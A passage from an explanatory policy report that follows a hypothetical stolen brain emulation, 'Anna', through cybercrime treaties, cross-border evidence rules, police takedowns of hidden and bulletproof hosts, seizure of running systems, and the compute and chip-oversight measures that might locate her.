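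Even this limited access was disputed. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* reports that Russia never signed the treaty because its representatives concluded that one article infringed its sovereignty. A former Council of Europe official says they misread the article.

A Second Additional Protocol, opened for signature in 2022, would let investigators skip some of the six stages. They could ask a provider in another member country directly for subscriber information, such as a customer's name and billing details, and ask a registrar who had registered a web address, as Digital Watch's *Council of Europe adopts second additional protocol on electronic evidence* explains. That could identify the operator in the commercial case, but not what he was running. The protocol needs five ratifications to take effect. Costa Rica's, in April 2026, was the fourth, and 52 states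 had signed by May, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

### What the UN Convention would add

The UN Convention is not yet in force. It needs 40 ratifications, and Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counted only three on 4 December 2026, along with 96 signatories. The United States has not signed. Germany signed on 1 June 2026, according to the UN Treaty Collection's French page, *Convention des Nations Unies contre la cybercriminalité* (United Nations), which lists Azerbaijan, Qatar and Viet Nam as the three full members.

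The treaty covers most of the offences in the Budapest Convention and adds grooming, the sharing of intimate images without consent, and money laundering. The larger change for Anna is that members must help each other collect electronic evidence of any "serious crime", which means any offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years. If Germany set a maximum that high for torturing an emulation, it could ask other members for evidence of the torture itself, although the treaty never mentions digital persons.

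The host country could still refuse to help if the act is not a crime under its own law (a lack of dual criminality), or if helping would harm its sovereignty, security or other essential interests. It may also choose to help even though the act is legal there. The treaty would therefore provide a procedure for cooperation without forcing an unwilling government to cooperate.

The duty to extradite is narrower than the duty to share evidence. It covers only the offences the treaty lists, so Germany could use it to obtain a hacker but not someone whose only crime was torturing Anna. If the host country refuses to extradite someone for a listed offence because he is its citizen, it must submit the case to its own prosecutors when Germany asks.

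The treaty also provides for emergency requests, but it defines an emergency as an imminent risk to the life or safety of a "natural person". Lawyers normally use that phrase for a human being as opposed to a company. An official deciding overnight whether Anna's copy qualified would probably say she did not.

Human rights groups object that the four-year threshold lets each government decide what counts as serious. A regime could set a five-year sentence for insulting the president and then ask other states for a critic's emails. Defenders answer that other states can refuse if the act is not a crime under their own law, or if they have substantial grounds to believe that the request aims to punish someone for political opinions, religion or ethnic origin. The treaty also rules out any interpretation that would permit the suppression of human rights. The Global Initiative, a research organisation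 on organised crime, sees the wide range of signatories as a sign that the wariest governments no longer think the risks outweigh the benefits.

The defence works well when the state receiving the request respects human rights, but it does little for a dissident whose data is in a country that also punishes dissent, since both governments will be content to cooperate. An emulation who had fled to a foreign server would face a further danger. She would herself be "electronic data", so her former government could request a copy of her as evidence, whereas it would have to extradite a human refugee. States can refuse political requests under both procedures, but courts normally examine an extradition much more closely than a request for files. A state that recognised digital persons should therefore treat any request for a mind as an extradition request.

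The three ratifications also show that a state can join the treaty without accepting all of it. Verdragenbank's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, records that Qatar does not consider itself bound by the articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and intimate images, and regards those articles as contrary to Islamic law and its social values. This does not mean that Qatar permits the material, but a haven might similarly opt out of an article on digital persons. All three members have also rejected the clause that lets one member take another to the International Court of Justice, so none of them could bring a case like Belgium's against Senegal under this treaty.

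### A protocol on digital persons

Governments have already proposed additions to the UN Convention, and Propp reports that a UN meeting in January 2027 will consider whether to negotiate a supplementary protocol. Anjum and Abdalla (2026) compare the proposals in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* China wants to add offences such as online gambling and spreading false information with AI. China also wants companies that supply advertising, technical support or payment services to be liable if they knew or should have known that they were helping criminals. Russia proposes a longer list of offences, which includes extremism, public disorder and any other intentional unlawful act that causes substantial harm through computers.

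Parts of both proposals could help Anna. The Chinese rule on suppliers would put pressure on the hosting company and the payment firm in the commercial case. The Russian clause might cover her torture, though it doesn't mention her. But a clause vague enough to cover a crime its drafters never thought of could also cover almost anything a government dislikes.

The European Union, Britain, Norway and New Zealand want a stricter test, under which a new offence should fill a gap in existing law. Norway adds that the use of computers should materially change the nature, scale or impact of the act. Offences against digital persons would easily meet both conditions, because nobody can copy or run a digital person without a computer, and the Torture Convention does not cover private captors. A short protocol could define unauthorised copying, unauthorised running and torture, extend the meaning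 of "emergency" to digital persons, and require members to extradite suspects or prosecute them. Dual criminality would then no longer block cooperation between its members.

The procedure is slow, however. The Convention must have at least 60 members before they can consider adopting a protocol, 57 more than it has now. If they cannot agree unanimously, two thirds of those voting can adopt it. Only members of the Convention can join the protocol, and none has to. The country with the servers could therefore join the Convention, obtain evidence from other members for its own cases, and stay out of the protocol that would protect Anna.

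A dispute about procedure could matter almost as much. In January 2026 governments failed to agree on rules for the conference that will supervise the treaty, mainly because they disagree about the role of civil society groups. Anjum and Abdalla describe proposals that would limit when these groups may speak and whether they may refer to conditions in particular countries. Digital persons have no government to speak for them, at least at first, so campaigners would probably bring the evidence of abuse to the conference. Under the strictest proposals, they might be allowed to attend but not to name the haven country.

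### Going straight to the company

Investigators can avoid much of this if their own courts have jurisdiction over the company that holds the data. In December 2013 a judge in New York issued a warrant for a suspected drug trafficker's emails, which Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft argued that an American warrant had no force in Ireland and that prosecutors should ask the Irish authorities for help. An appeal court agreed in 2016. In March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires companies under American jurisdiction to hand over data they control wherever they store it.

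The same law lets the United States make agreements under which a trusted country's investigators can send orders directly to American companies. Those with Britain and Australia took effect in 2022 and 2024. According to an American Justice Department report to Congress, British agencies sent more than 20,000 requests to American companies in the first two years, while American agencies sent 63 to British companies, because the large providers are mostly in the United States. The British agreement covers offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and the conduct does not have to be a crime in both countries. If Britain made torturing digital persons such an offence, its police could obtain evidence from an American provider even if the United States had not banned it. German police could send such orders only if Germany or the EU made a similar agreement with the United States.

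The EU's e-Evidence Regulation has applied since 18 August 2026. It allows a German judge to order a provider in almost any other member state to produce stored data within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency. The rules also cover foreign providers that offer services in the EU and require them to name an establishment or representative there to receive orders. A provider that disobeys risks a fine of up to two per cent of its worldwide turnover.

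Some of the old conditions remain. Investigators can normally demand the contents of an account only if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least three years. The authorities in the provider's country often receive notice and may object that the act is legal there, unless the offence falls in a listed category and carries such a sentence. The list includes kidnapping and computer-related crime, and Germany could argue that running a stolen person is both.

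An order for evidence also doesn't free anybody, because it only obliges the company to hand over data. Stopping the run would require a separate order. A cooperative company might close the account as soon as it learned what was on it, and its software might then delete Anna along with everything else. The police should therefore have her data preserved before they explain what they are investigating.

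These shortcuts work only if the company has something to lose, as Yahoo did in France. A small hosting company in the commercial case may have no offices, staff or customers in Europe. Such a company has no reason to appoint a representative there, nobody can collect the fine, and its own country may forbid it to send customers' data to foreign police. Some hosts advertise that they ignore such orders. If the operator keeps his own servers in a warehouse, there is no hosting company to order. A court can order the operator himself to produce the data, but that warns him, and he has the most reason to destroy it.

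### What the treaties could do for Anna

In the commercial case, each instrument could help with part of the work:

| Instrument | What it could obtain | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mutual legal assistance | Evidence, and a search of the data centre | The host may refuse because running Anna is legal there |
| Budapest Convention | Quick preservation of data, and evidence of the break-in at the clinic | It has no offence of running or torturing a person |
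| Second Additional Protocol, once in force | The operator's name and billing details | It reaches only providers in member countries and does not show what runs |
| UN Convention, once in force | Prosecution of the operator for keeping a stolen scan | The copying must count as a listed crime, and help with the torture charge is optional |
| CLOUD Act agreements | Data from American companies, wherever they store it | Germany needs an agreement, and the host must be under American jurisdiction |
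| EU e-Evidence rules | Stored data within ten days | The provider must do business in the EU |

Germany therefore has the best chance if the operator chooses a reputable provider. A careful operator will choose a provider that does no business in Europe and is based in a country that has joined none of these treaties.

In the solitary case, the German police need no foreign help as long as the employee stays at home with his computer. They might still want records from abroad, for example if he kept a backup with an American company or boasted on a foreign forum, and the direct routes to providers would work well for that. If he fled with the machine, they could seek his extradition for the theft of the scan from any country that also punishes it. They would also have to ask for the computer, because an extradition request covers only the suspect and not the machine that holds Anna.

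## Can police find a server whose location is hidden?

A prosecutor cannot ask another country for help until she knows which country to ask. In the commercial case, the police may know that a business sells access to Anna, and may even have bought a session, without knowing where her server is. The operator can keep them from finding out by concealing the server's address or renting from a company that ignores the police.

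### Onion services and bulletproof hosts

An ordinary website has a numerical address that leads to the company hosting it, and the police can ask that company who its customer is. An onion service publishes no such address. It runs over Tor, a network of several thousand relays, which are computers that volunteers lend to pass traffic along. A visit takes four steps:

1. The service chooses a few relays as contact points and publishes a signed notice that lists them.
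2. The visitor's software reads the notice and picks another relay as a meeting point.
3. It tells the service about the meeting point through one of the contact points.
4. Both sides connect to the meeting point through chains of relays. Each relay knows only the computers directly before and after it.

An onion service hides the server's location from the visitor and the meeting point, and the visitor's location from the operator. Newspapers use onion services to receive documents from sources, so using one is not evidence of a crime.

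A bulletproof host, which sells a promise to ignore complaints and police requests, may have a visible address. The US Department of Justice's *“Bulletproof” website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026) describes one such company, Virtualine, which advertised on criminal forums that it accepted everything except "child contents and terrorism activities". It also offered to move a customer's servers to an unconnected shell company if police made an official request about that customer. In January 2026 it began to receive notices that a forum it hosted was selling sexual images of children. Police in Germany, Canada and Australia wrote to it, as did NCMEC and a victim's lawyer. Virtualine kept the forum online and helped its operators build a second site.

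### How police found earlier sites

The best-known hidden sites that police have closed sold drugs or images of child abuse:

| Operation | What led police to the site or its users | Time taken | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playpen (2015) | A configuration error exposed the server, and police software then identified users | About two months from tip to takeover | About 900 arrests, and 351 children identified or rescued |
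| Onymous (2014) | An undercover agent, an operator's email address and probably traffic analysis | About a year for the main site | 17 arrests and 27 sites closed |
| Welcome to Video (2018) | An address in the site's own code, and bitcoin payments | About six months | 337 arrests and 23 children rescued |
| Kidflix (2025) | Payments identified users, but police have not explained how they found the server | About three years | 79 arrests and 39 children protected |
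| Alice (2026) | Bitcoin payments | Nearly five years | 440 customers identified, and an arrest warrant for the operator |
| Norwegian-led operation (2026) | Cryptocurrency payments | Late May to mid-June | 28 arrests and three children rescued |

Several operators of hidden sites exposed their servers or themselves by mistake. In December 2014, a foreign police force told the FBI that Playpen had revealed an American IP address, which led agents to a hosting company in North Carolina. Welcome to Video's server was in the South Korean home of its operator, Jong Woo Son, and its IP address was visible in the code of the site's pages. Blake Benthall, who ran the drug market Silk Road 2.0, had rented his server using an email address that contained his name.

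Police have identified the most customers through their payments. Bitcoin records every transfer on a public ledger, and the exchanges that turn it into ordinary money often know who their clients are. In the Kidflix case, police identified 1,393 suspects by analysing payments, according to The Hacker News (2025). CDE Almería's *Global crackdown on Kidflix* reports that most of them matched records Europol already held. The suspects in the Norwegian-led operation had paid in Monero, according to Euronews' *Norway police says 28 arrested in international child porn sting* (2026). Monero is designed to conceal who pays whom, but investigators still identified buyers and, according to OCCRP's *Seven-Country Operation Nets 28 Child Abuse Suspects* (2026), two alleged sellers.

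Police have also joined or taken over the sites they were investigating. An undercover American agent worked on Silk Road 2.0's support staff from its launch. After arresting Playpen's operator, the FBI ran the site for 13 days and used it to install software on visitors' computers that sent back their real IP addresses.

Traffic analysis is rarer, at least in the public record. It means comparing the timing or pattern of data at different points in the network to work out who is communicating with whom. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University ran Tor relays for several months in 2014, and a judge later confirmed that the FBI had used a subpoena to get a Silk Road 2.0 staff member's IP address from the university. In 2024 German reporters revealed that police had used timing analysis to find an administrator of the abuse forum Boystown.

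A seized server can then lead to its users. In Operation TorNado, police arrested 354 people who had traded on drug markets and similar sites. Lahousse (2026) points out in *Markt dicht, jacht open, 354 darkwebaanhoudingen* that the five main markets were already offline. One of them, Archetyp, had more than 600,000 users, most of whom were not among the 354 arrested.

The number of sites closed is a poor measure of success. Europol first announced that Operation Onymous had closed more than 400 hidden services, but the corrected count was 27 sites, because one site can have many onion addresses. In Operation Alice, one man ran 373,000 addresses. heise online's *Operation Alice* (2026) explains that he advertised abuse images, took buyers' money and delivered nothing. He lives in China and remains out of reach of the German police. An alleged operator of similar fake sites lived in Germany,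 and special forces arrested him at his flat in Bremen in June 2026, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Spezialkräfte nehmen mutmaßlichen Betreiber von Darknet-Seite fest*.

A list of takedowns also leaves out every site that police never found. It proves that police can find some hidden servers, but it cannot be used to estimate how likely they are to rescue Anna. Even successful investigations take a long time. The Kidflix investigation took three years, which would be 30 years for an emulation running at ten times human speed.

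### The CyberBunker

German police took even longer to shut down a bulletproof host in their own country. The fullest account is BGH (2023), the Federal Court of Justice judgment that upheld the convictions of the host's operators.

The main defendant had opened a data centre in a former NATO bunker in the Netherlands around 2000. After a fire there in 2002, firefighters found a drug laboratory among the servers, according to Krebs on Security (2019). In 2013 a foundation he chaired bought another bunker, in the German town of Traben-Trarbach, from the German state. That bunker had five underground floors and more than 300 rooms.

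The company promised to keep its customers online "no matter what", unless they dealt in child pornography or terrorism. It did not ask for customers' names, and they paid more than 90 per cent of the rent in bitcoin. Its website suggested that the servers were still in the Netherlands, and most of its internet addresses belonged on paper to a Dutch shell company, so police enquiries went there. The staff left about 80 per cent of abuse reports unread. Its customers included one of the world's largest online drug markets, where sellers made almost 240,000 sales. Despite the stated exception, some customers also distributed sexual images of children.

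On 26 September 2019, after a five-year investigation, more than 600 officers raided the bunker and seized about 200 servers. Data Center Dynamics reports that none of the suspects was inside. Police arrested seven people elsewhere, some at a local restaurant.

One way to find such a host is to look for a network that keeps changing its internet suppliers, because suppliers tend to drop customers who attract complaints. Kopp, Strehle and Hohlfeld (2021), in *CyberBunker 2.0*, found that this method would have missed the bunker, which had kept the same suppliers for years. Its web traffic did contain an unusual number of packets of 200 to 300 bytes, which they linked to the control of hijacked computers. But they already knew which addresses to examine, so the study does not show that anyone could have picked the bunker out from the rest of the internet.

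In December 2021 a court in Trier convicted eight people of belonging to a criminal organisation. The longest sentence was five years and nine months. The court also acquitted all eight of aiding about 250,000 crimes by their customers, as AP reports. The judges could not establish that the defendants knew what a particular customer was doing when they helped him.

That acquittal exposes a weakness in a ban on "knowingly" contributing to an unauthorised run. A host who never looks at his servers could plausibly claim not to know about Anna. The charge of belonging to a criminal organisation avoids this problem, because the court could infer the group's purpose from how it did business overall. But the charge requires at least three people, and it punishes the organisation rather than the harm to any one victim.

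*Darknet operators of "cyber bunker" convicted and sentenced in Germany* (Dissent, 2021) quotes a prosecutor who said that the raid led to 227 further cases, most of which his office had to drop because it could not identify the customers. Failing to identify customers would matter less in the commercial case than it does for drugs, because the machine that police seize is also where Anna is held captive.

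The most alarming detail for Anna is that the main defendant destroyed a server's hard disk after an authority asked about a drug market hosted on it. If that disk had held the only copy of Anna, the enquiry would have led to her death.

### Whether customers of blacklisted hosts merely move

Governments have recently tried to weaken bulletproof hosts with sanctions, which freeze a company's assets and forbid others to do business with it. *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering* (Martin, 2026) lists the main actions. The United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers in February 2025, and Dutch police seized 127 of its servers that week. The United States sanctioned Aeza Group in July 2025, and all three countries sanctioned Media Land in November. In May 2026 Dutch police arrested two men and seized 800 servers linked to Stark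 Industries, a host under EU sanctions. Investigators said another company had taken over Stark's infrastructure after the sanctions. In October the FBI seized Virtualine's web address, but American prosecutors named no operators and announced no charges.

The best evidence on what customers do next concerns Alexander Volosovik, the Russian behind Media Land, who also ran a service that hid criminal websites behind constantly changing addresses. Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026) tracked 2,240 of his customers' domains before and after he vanished from the market in April 2026:

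- 1,156 were still using his known infrastructure in June.
- 283 were active elsewhere, or on machines that the firm had not linked to him.
- 801 were no longer active.

So most of the surviving customers had not moved. Criminals abandon many such domains within weeks anyway, so the police cannot take credit for all 801 inactive ones. The effect of the sanctions is also hard to isolate, because Volosovik vanished around the time a Russian court put him under house arrest in a fraud case. But he still had these customers five months after the sanctions on Media Land, which suggests that sanctions alone had not driven them away. Former resellers soon advertised replacement services.

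*Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) found a similar recovery in another criminal market, websites that sell attacks meant to overload other websites. It studied two waves of police action. Visits to the seized addresses fell by 80 to 90 per cent after the first wave, though some sites returned under new addresses. The second wave cut visits to the new addresses by 70 per cent, but traffic recovered within two weeks.

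Anna's captor would find it harder to move to a new host than these customers did. A fraudulent web page is a few small files, while Anna's model could take more than a week to transfer. Few disreputable hosts are likely to have enough hardware to run it. Some customers who have to move also end up within reach of the law. Of the domains that left Volosovik's service, 84 went to Cloudflare, a large American company that a court can order to disclose what it knows.

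### Searching a computer that could be anywhere

The software that the FBI used on Playpen's visitors raises a legal difficulty. A judge in Virginia signed a single warrant covering every computer that logged in, but agents could not know beforehand where those computers were. More than 8,000 of them turned out to be in 120 countries.

At the time, American rules generally let a magistrate judge authorise searches only within her own district. Many defendants argued that the warrant was therefore invalid, and several trial judges threw out the evidence. Eleven federal appeal courts considered the warrant and disagreed about whether it was lawful, but all admitted the evidence, mostly because the agents had relied on the warrant in good faith. In one case prosecutors dropped the charges because they did not want to reveal how the software worked. Since December 2016 the rules have allowed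 a judge to authorise a remote search outside her district if someone has used technology to hide the computer's location.

That change settled which American judge may sign the warrant, but it could not give her authority in other countries. In *Searching Places Unknown* (2017), the law professor Ahmed Ghappour argues that police hacking on hidden networks could become the largest expansion of American law enforcement abroad in history. He warns that ordinary investigators would be making decisions that can damage foreign relations, and he would have officials responsible for foreign policy make them instead. He had earlier suggested that the hacking software should first report only which country the server is in, so that agents could ask that country's government for help.

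Kerr and the international lawyer Sean Murphy replied that Ghappour had exaggerated the danger. The Playpen case partly supports them, since foreign police used the FBI's leads to make 548 arrests, more than the Americans made at home. But countries sometimes object. In 2002 Russia's security service opened a criminal case against an FBI agent who had downloaded evidence from computers in Russia two years earlier.

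Playpen is also an easy case, because almost every government wants to catch people who trade images of child abuse. The country that hosts Anna's server permits what the operator is doing, so it has more reason to treat a German hacking operation as a breach of the rule against policing abroad. Ghappour's suggestion of a program that reports only the country fits Anna's case well, because it would show the prosecutor where to send her request without having to read or alter Anna's mind. German law already allows secret remote searches for a fixed list of especially serious crimes, and the legislature could add the torture of a digital person to that list.

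### Customers, payments and traffic

All the sites in these operations had to deal with strangers, any of whom might be a police officer. Customers had to find the sites and send money, and data had to travel in both directions. A commercial site hosting digital persons has the same weaknesses. It may have fewer customers than an image site, but each visit requires a live connection, and the hosting bill will be much larger.

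The FBI kept Playpen running for two weeks after capturing it, and critics objected that the FBI was itself distributing images of abuse. Doing the same in Anna's case would be much harder to defend, because police would be holding her captive while they identified the site's customers. They might instead connect the customers to an imitation, such as a language model trained on records of earlier sessions, which would not need to be conscious to keep a customer talking for a few days.

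In the solitary case there is nothing comparable to trace. Son's server was in his home too, but investigators found it because it served a public website. The employee's computer serves nobody, and without a network connection the police cannot search it remotely either. They would have to learn about it in some other way:

- **The theft.** If the clinic records who opens each scan, an audit could produce a short list of suspects, and a judge could authorise a search of their homes. Investigators would then start from a person and would not need to find a hidden machine.
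- **Purchases.** The employee needs a few dozen large hard disks and a great deal of computing equipment. Such orders prove nothing alone, but they could turn one name on the clinic's list into a serious suspect.
- **Informants.** A partner, flatmate or repairer may see the machine, or the employee may boast about it.
- **An unrelated search.** Officers looking for drugs or stolen goods may come across the computer, and German law lets them provisionally seize evidence of a different crime.

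The clinic's records are the most promising of these, because they do not depend on luck. Chance discoveries happen, as when firefighters entered the first CyberBunker, but they are too rare to rely on. If the police search one home in a thousand each year for other reasons, the chance that they search a captor's home within ten years is about one per cent. A search is more likely if he commits other crimes, as many of the Kidflix suspects had. Officers who searched his home would still have to recognise that the files on the computer were a person.

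### Seizing the machine without losing the victim

Switching off a server full of images doesn't harm the children in them, but cutting the power to Anna's machine could erase her life since the last backup or leave her locked on an encrypted disk. It would also destroy any evidence held only in working memory.

Police already face part of this problem with encrypted computers. In 2013 FBI agents arrested Ross Ulbricht, who ran the original Silk Road, in a San Francisco library, and staged a quarrel behind him so they could take his laptop while it was unlocked. In one search during Operation Alice, police stopped a suspect's dead man's switch from deleting his data, according to heise online. Both seizures depended on surprise, so police looking for Anna should not begin by writing to her host.

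Once the police control the room, they should keep the power on and cut off outside access, in case the operator tries to delete her remotely. But cutting the connection is risky if she is running across several sites, because the parts may fail without each other. The police would then have to secure all the sites at the same time, perhaps in several countries.

The next step is to save Anna, and the usual method would not work. Investigators often copy a computer's memory while it is running and accept that the contents change a little during the copying. If copying Anna takes nine days, the first part of the copy will be more than a week older than the last, and the result may not be a working mind. Officers would have to pause the program before copying it, so that every part of the copy dates from the same instant. They would need a specialist who understands the emulation software,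 and the operator may be the only person who knows how to pause it safely. A court could reduce his sentence if he helped. If Anna runs across hundreds of machines in a data centre, the police may have to occupy the building rather than remove the equipment.

The saved copy would be both a person and the main exhibit at the trial. Defence lawyers normally receive a copy of digital evidence, but copying Anna for them would create another unauthorised copy, which might leak. American law deals with a similar problem for images of child abuse by letting the defence examine them only on government or court premises. A court could apply the same rule to Anna's saved state and forbid both sides from running it.

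She could remain paused during the trial without feeling the delay, but friends and relatives outside would grow older, and the prosecution would lose its most important witness. As soon as a sealed copy of the evidence is safe, a guardian independent of the police should therefore decide when and where to wake her.

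## Could a running emulation be recognised by its use of computing power?

A computer with no customers and no network connection still uses electricity and gives off heat, and someone had to buy its chips. If running Anna takes an enormous amount of computing, these traces could lead the police to her even when there are no customer payments or server address to follow. If it takes little, her machine may be hard to distinguish from an ordinary computer.

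### How much computing a human emulation needs

According to Zanichelli and colleagues, Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 *Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap* estimated that emulating a human brain would require between 10^15 and 10^30 operations per second. The highest figure is a thousand trillion times the lowest because nobody knows how much biological detail an emulation must include. A program that only tracks when each neuron fires needs far less computing power than one that tracks the chemistry inside each neuron.

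A rough count shows where the lower figures come from. The simplest common model of a firing neuron takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond, so the brain's 86 billion neurons alone need around 10^15 operations per second. The connections between them need more computation, because such simulations typically update each of the roughly 100 trillion synapses every 0.1 milliseconds, or 10^18 updates per second in total. The program can avoid most of this work by updating a synapse only when a signal reaches it. If neurons fire once a second on average, this reduces the number of updates to 10^14 per second. Zanichelli and colleagues expect this "event-driven" method to cut the total by a few orders of magnitude, although keeping track of the events also takes computation, and the more detailed neuron models are hard to run this way.

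Their own estimates cover two versions of a human brain, one with the simple neurons and one that divides each neuron into five electrically distinct parts and lets synapses strengthen or weaken for short periods. A human emulation updated at fixed intervals would need a very large cluster, but xAI's Colossus would have enough capacity. Its 100,000 Nvidia H100 processors could in theory perform about 10^20 operations per second. The true requirement may be higher, because both versions omit much of the brain's biology and could not form lasting new memories.

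An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second and draws about 700 watts, so it makes a convenient unit:

| Operations per second | H100-class processors | Power for the processors | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 1 | 0.7 kilowatts | Anyone with a powerful workstation |
| 10^18 | 1,000 | 0.7 megawatts, or about 1 megawatt with cooling | A company, or a rich customer of one |
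| 10^22 | 10 million | 7 gigawatts | A state or one of the largest AI companies |
| 10^30 | 10^15 | More than the world generates | Nobody |

At the lowest figure, the solitary case is feasible, and the police would have almost no unusual use of computing power to look for. At 10^18, the employee could not run Anna at normal speed from a house, because a household electricity connection supplies at most a few tens of kilowatts. A business could, but renting the processors at two dollars an hour each would cost $17.5 million a year for one copy of Anna. It would need many customers or very rich ones, and its hosting company would know it was an important client. At 10^22, running Anna would take the output of about seven large nuclear reactors. Nobody could do that in secret, and the law would mainly have to restrain governments and a handful of companies.

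These figures will change as chips get faster. Peak processing speed has roughly tripled every two years, and if that continues, in about 13 years one chip will be as fast as a thousand of today's.

### Memory, and running Anna slowly

Memory and data transfer may be tighter limits than processing speed. Even if one H100 could do the arithmetic, Anna's 1,000-terabyte model would still need the memory of 12,500 H100s. The Roadmap's lowest storage figure, 5 × 10^15 bits or 625 terabytes, is not much smaller. Zanichelli and colleagues regard memory and the links between chips as the main bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains. Memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold every two years, and link bandwidth 1.4-fold. At those rates, a thousandfold improvement would take 29 years for memory bandwidth and 41 for link bandwidth. A home computer may therefore be able to do Anna's arithmetic long before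 it can move her data fast enough.

The employee could get round this by running her slowly. Suppose he keeps her on a few dozen solid-state drives that can together read 200 gigabytes per second. Reading the whole model once would take 5,000 seconds. With the event-driven method, one second of Anna's life would need roughly one pass, so she would run 5,000 times slower than normal and experience less than two hours in a year. With updates every 0.1 milliseconds, one second of her life would need 10,000 passes and take about a year and a half. Both figures are best cases because they count only reading time.

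A shortage of computing power therefore slows an emulation but does not prevent it from running. Running slowly protects Anna to some extent, because she experiences little of her captivity and nobody can hold a conversation with her. But a patient captor could run her slowly now and move her to better hardware later.

The operator might not need AI processors. About 250 ordinary servers with four terabytes of memory each could hold the emulation. They would do the arithmetic more slowly, but if memory is the bottleneck, that might matter less than it does for an AI model. This makes it harder to borrow the methods that governments are developing for AI, because those methods concentrate on AI chips.

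### Keeping track of chips and their users

Compute oversight means monitoring the hardware and electricity that large AI systems need. Its supporters like it because chips are physical objects that officials can count, whereas software is easy to copy. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 possible mechanisms by how close they are to working.

A chip registry would give every advanced chip an identity and record who holds it, from factory to scrapyard. Ansari considers this achievable soon, partly because fewer than two dozen plants could make such chips in 2023. Police could use a registry to learn who owns a thousand H100s. It would be much less useful for finding a single H100, and it would probably omit ordinary servers.

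A location check relies on the speed of light. As Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. If the reply arrives within ten milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal could have made a longer round trip in that time. An operator can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it arrive sooner. The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to prove its identity. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that anyone who extracted this key could fake the chip's location.

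Cloud providers could also check who their customers are, as banks do. They already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. These checks suit the commercial case because they could link a large rental to a named customer. However, a customer can still divide the work among several companies or countries, and someone who owns their computer has no provider to identify them.

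The most ambitious proposal is for chips to count their own operations and report the total. The H100 has counters that could do part of this, but Nvidia built them to find faults, not to resist a dishonest owner. Ansari cites an estimate that a secure version would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough to matter.

### What the law requires so far

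None of these measures is a general legal duty. A 2023 US executive order on AI called for cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report very large clusters, but the next administration revoked it in January 2025.

Location checks are closer to becoming law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists several ways to confirm where exported AI chips are, including audits at the buyer's premises, certification by an American company that controls the chips, and signals exchanged with a trusted server. A later version, which a House committee passed in March 2026, would give the government up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism of this kind. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) reports that in mid-November Congress was still negotiating whether to put the bill into the annual defence act, with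 a final text due in December.

Industry accounts conflict on whether the checks would work. Nvidia's trade association publicly called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) relays a congressman's account that Nvidia's own staff had privately told him the checks were feasible. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a study from a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends signal-based checks backed by physical inspections. It expects them to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but says their shortcomings have received too little attention.

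Rehman objects that the bill's "periodic" audits need not be a surprise, so a dishonest buyer could move his chips before the inspectors came. An operator with advance notice could just as easily move Anna. In any case, the bill concerns smuggling. If someone in Germany bought an American chip legally and ran Anna on it, a location check would show only that the chip was in Germany.

Existing thresholds also fit Anna poorly. The revoked American order covered clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, enough to run a hundred copies of Anna at 10^18 each. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers who train a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 operations in total. Anna would pass that number in 116 days, but her operations would not count because they would run a finished model rather than train one.

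### What a meter or a heat camera can show

Electricity companies already measure how much power a building uses, and Ansari considers this a workable way to find large computing sites. Training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. A thousand H100 chips with their cooling would use about 24,000 kilowatt-hours a day. Infrared cameras can also detect undeclared data centres by their heat.

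Neither method reveals what the machines are for. Climate models and financial simulations also use a lot of power for long periods, and Ansari found no published study of how often power readings alone would lead to a false accusation of AI training. In May 2021, police in England's West Midlands raided an industrial unit they believed was a cannabis farm, partly because a drone had detected a lot of heat. They found about 100 machines mining bitcoin with stolen electricity.

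That mistake could easily happen with Anna. In the commercial case, one megawatt would stand out in a warehouse but not in a data centre that uses a hundred megawatts. In the solitary case, an electric car charger can draw 11 kilowatts, as much as 15 H100s, but a car finishes charging, while Anna's machine would probably run day and night. A steady load is therefore more suspicious than a high one, though aquariums and home servers also draw power steadily.

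The law may also prevent police from searching for the heat given off by hidden computers. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the US Supreme Court held that officers needed a warrant to point a heat camera at a private house where they suspected someone was growing cannabis. Under that rule, police could use heat to support a suspicion they already had, but they could not scan a whole neighbourhood.

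### Telling AI training from other work

More detailed readings can distinguish between programs that use similar amounts of power. Inferring what kind of program a computer is running from such readings is called workload classification. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests whether this method can detect AI training. Detecting training would matter for a treaty that restricted it but allowed the use of finished models.

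They took nine readings from each graphics processor once a second:

- how busy the processor and its memory were
- how much memory was in use
- power draw and temperature
- the clock speeds of the processor and the memory
- the amount of data moving in and out

Rahman and Tajdari collected about 445,000 sets of readings over 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, from a laptop chip to recent data-centre hardware. None of these readings exposes the program or its data. They trained AI models in 867 of the runs and used trained models in 352. The other 185 covered idle machines and work such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering.

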